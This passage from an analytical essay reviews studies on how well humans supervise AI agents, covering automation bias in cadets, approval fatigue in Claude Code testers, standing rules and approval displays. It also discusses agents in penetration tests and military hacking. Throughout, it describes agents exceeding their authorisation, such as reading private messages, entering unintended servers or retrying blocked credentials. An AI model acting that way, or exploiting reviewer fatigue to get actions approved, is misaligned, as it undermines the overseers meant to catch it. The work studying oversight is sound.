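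These rates measure how easily advice swayed people, not how often it misled them, since the advice was often correct. The participants were also members of the public, surveyed in 2022, before today's agents existed.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were an estimated 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, based on the study's statistical model.

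Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent respectively. Both figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds, close to the 516 used in the analysis.

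The cadets are the participants in these studies most like trained military operators, and their results give some reason to think that military education helps. But Kahn and colleagues could not isolate its effect, because the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, and the surveys were three years apart. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, such as doing nothing when the agent logs in to the wrong company's server and no alarm sounds. These errors are the main danger for an operator on the loop.

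As agents improve, reviewers may miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the tests were relevant, but an agency that tells its operators an agent is certified should expect them to challenge it less. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues also found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

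### Approval fatigue

The aircraft test had ten rounds, but a person who supervises an agent may face hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether human approval catches mistakes. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. In each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

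Only six testers caught a command that the automated check had missed. If either the tester or the software could have blocked each command, together they would have stopped 943. The testers would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point over the software alone.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in somebody else's test environment, where a bad command would have no consequences for them. An operator who might cause a diplomatic crisis would presumably be more careful. But the planted commands were meant to be obvious, and a request to log in to a supplier's server would look much more ordinary. The experiment is good evidence that attention fades over a long series of requests, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes a trained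 officer would miss.

Anthropic's test also covered only a narrow kind of judgement, whether a command is dangerous. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can act in the spirit of the law of war without a human always in the loop, and argue that agents may prevent errors that people make under stress. Anthropic's results support that argument for screening dangerous commands. They have no bearing on whether software should decide how long a hospital can go without power, because neither the testers nor the software were asked questions like that.

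Usage data show that Claude Code users, whose own work is at stake, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of requests were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This isn't a rate of caught mistakes, because users may often reject a plan when they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage much more with a proposal for a whole piece of work than with a single command.

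Many people avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the request didn't tell them enough in 31, for example by showing the command that would run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems. These reports can't show how often review fails overall, but military hacking tools could easily present requests just as badly.

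### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approvals but also interrupt it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. In effect, users moved from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

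Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right, but the data don't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer can also usually undo a mistake and can see the code it affected, unlike an intelligence officer whose AI agent has entered a third country's server.

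The same data suggest that humans supervise agents less on harder work. On Anthropic's platform for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, a category that includes finding zero-days. These figures rely on Claude's classification of the tasks and of human involvement, and they don't count any reviews that took place outside the platform.

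Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions could help an operator who can't follow every action, but the agent asks them only when it detects its own uncertainty. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 often found reasons to dismiss their doubts.

### Rules set in advance

Asking people fewer questions might reduce fatigue. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

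The people who reviewed everything blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive actions, while those with standing rules blocked about 40 per cent. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Getting fewer requests did not make them review the remaining ones better. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, though the experiment can't confirm that.

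In a third group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven excessive actions that should have been refused, but users approved these seven 46 per cent of the time.

Some of these actions were harmless, and a user might have welcomed them. For example, most participants in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Intelligence officers can compare each request with a written authorisation, which should make it easier to recognise actions that go beyond it. But they would still face the problem the experiment illustrates, which is that an unauthorised action can look useful. An officer whose job is to collect information may see an administrator's password for a supplier's server as a lucky find.

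### Supervised and unsupervised agents in penetration tests

Penetration tests, in which people or software break into a network with its owner's permission, come closest to the work of a state hacking team. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. It reported nine real flaws and, judging by the 82 per cent of its submissions that were valid, about two false ones. The agents had more false positives than the professionals.

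That experiment compares agents with people, so it doesn't show what a supervisor would add to an agent. Research on PentestGPT, an early system in which a language model suggested each move and a person ran the tools, comes closer to showing this. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) calls this reliance on a person a bottleneck. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares the supervised version with a later autonomous one, but the later version also uses a newer, different model. The researchers warn that the comparison therefore can't show what caused any difference in performance.

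Removing the person clearly saves time, but these tests don't show how many mistakes the person was catching. Measuring how well an agent finds flaws doesn't show this either, since an agent could find every flaw in a ministry's network and still break into a hospital it wasn't meant to target. If a military cyber command ran practice missions with and without a supervisor, it could measure what the supervisor adds as well as how often the agent stops.

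### Better-informed approvals and their cost

Reviewers do better when they can see how a request fits into the whole operation. Suppose an agent is allowed to copy the defence ministry's mail but not the veterans' hospital's. It compresses both organisations' mailboxes into one file, and two hours later it asks to send that file to the agency's own server. The destination is approved and the file name looks right, so an operator who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

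*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying approval requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 per display, made 960 decisions about an agent's office tasks.

| What reviewers saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
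| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two displays. The best display also relied on separate software that recorded what the agent had done, without using the agent's own account. An agency could record its agent's commands in the same way, but it would often lack a complete record of what happened on someone else's network.

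Better review takes longer. At 33.2 seconds per decision, one person can handle about 108 requests an hour. If an agent takes 7,200 actions an hour, that person can review only about one in 66, so somebody has to choose which actions to review, preferably by the effect each could have.

Careful reviewers also refuse more legitimate requests. Half the requests in the experiment were bad, a far higher share than an operator should normally see. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were bad and reviewers performed as they did with the best display, they would stop about eight of the 10 but also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones. But people who rarely see a violation would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

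Software can do some of this checking. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions by itself, the number of harmful actions one agent completed in 120 runs fell from 52 to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks it finished fell from 104 to 100. Anthropic relies on its automated check for ordinary work but advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software can enforce only the limits someone has given it, and it may be no better than a person at telling who owns a server.

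*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting people either deny a single action or rule out an entire approach. If an operator denies only the use of one password for the supplier's server, a persistent agent may try another. Ruling out the server would prevent that, but it might also block a route the operator would later have approved.

Since none of these experiments tested the people who would supervise a state's agents, an agency should test its own operators. It could plant an occasional out-of-bounds request among the real ones, as Anthropic's researchers did, and record how often operators approve it at the start and end of a shift. This would show when to replace a tired operator and remind everyone that bad requests occur. The planted requests would take some of the operators' time, and the agency would have to ensure that approving one had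 no effect on the real operation.
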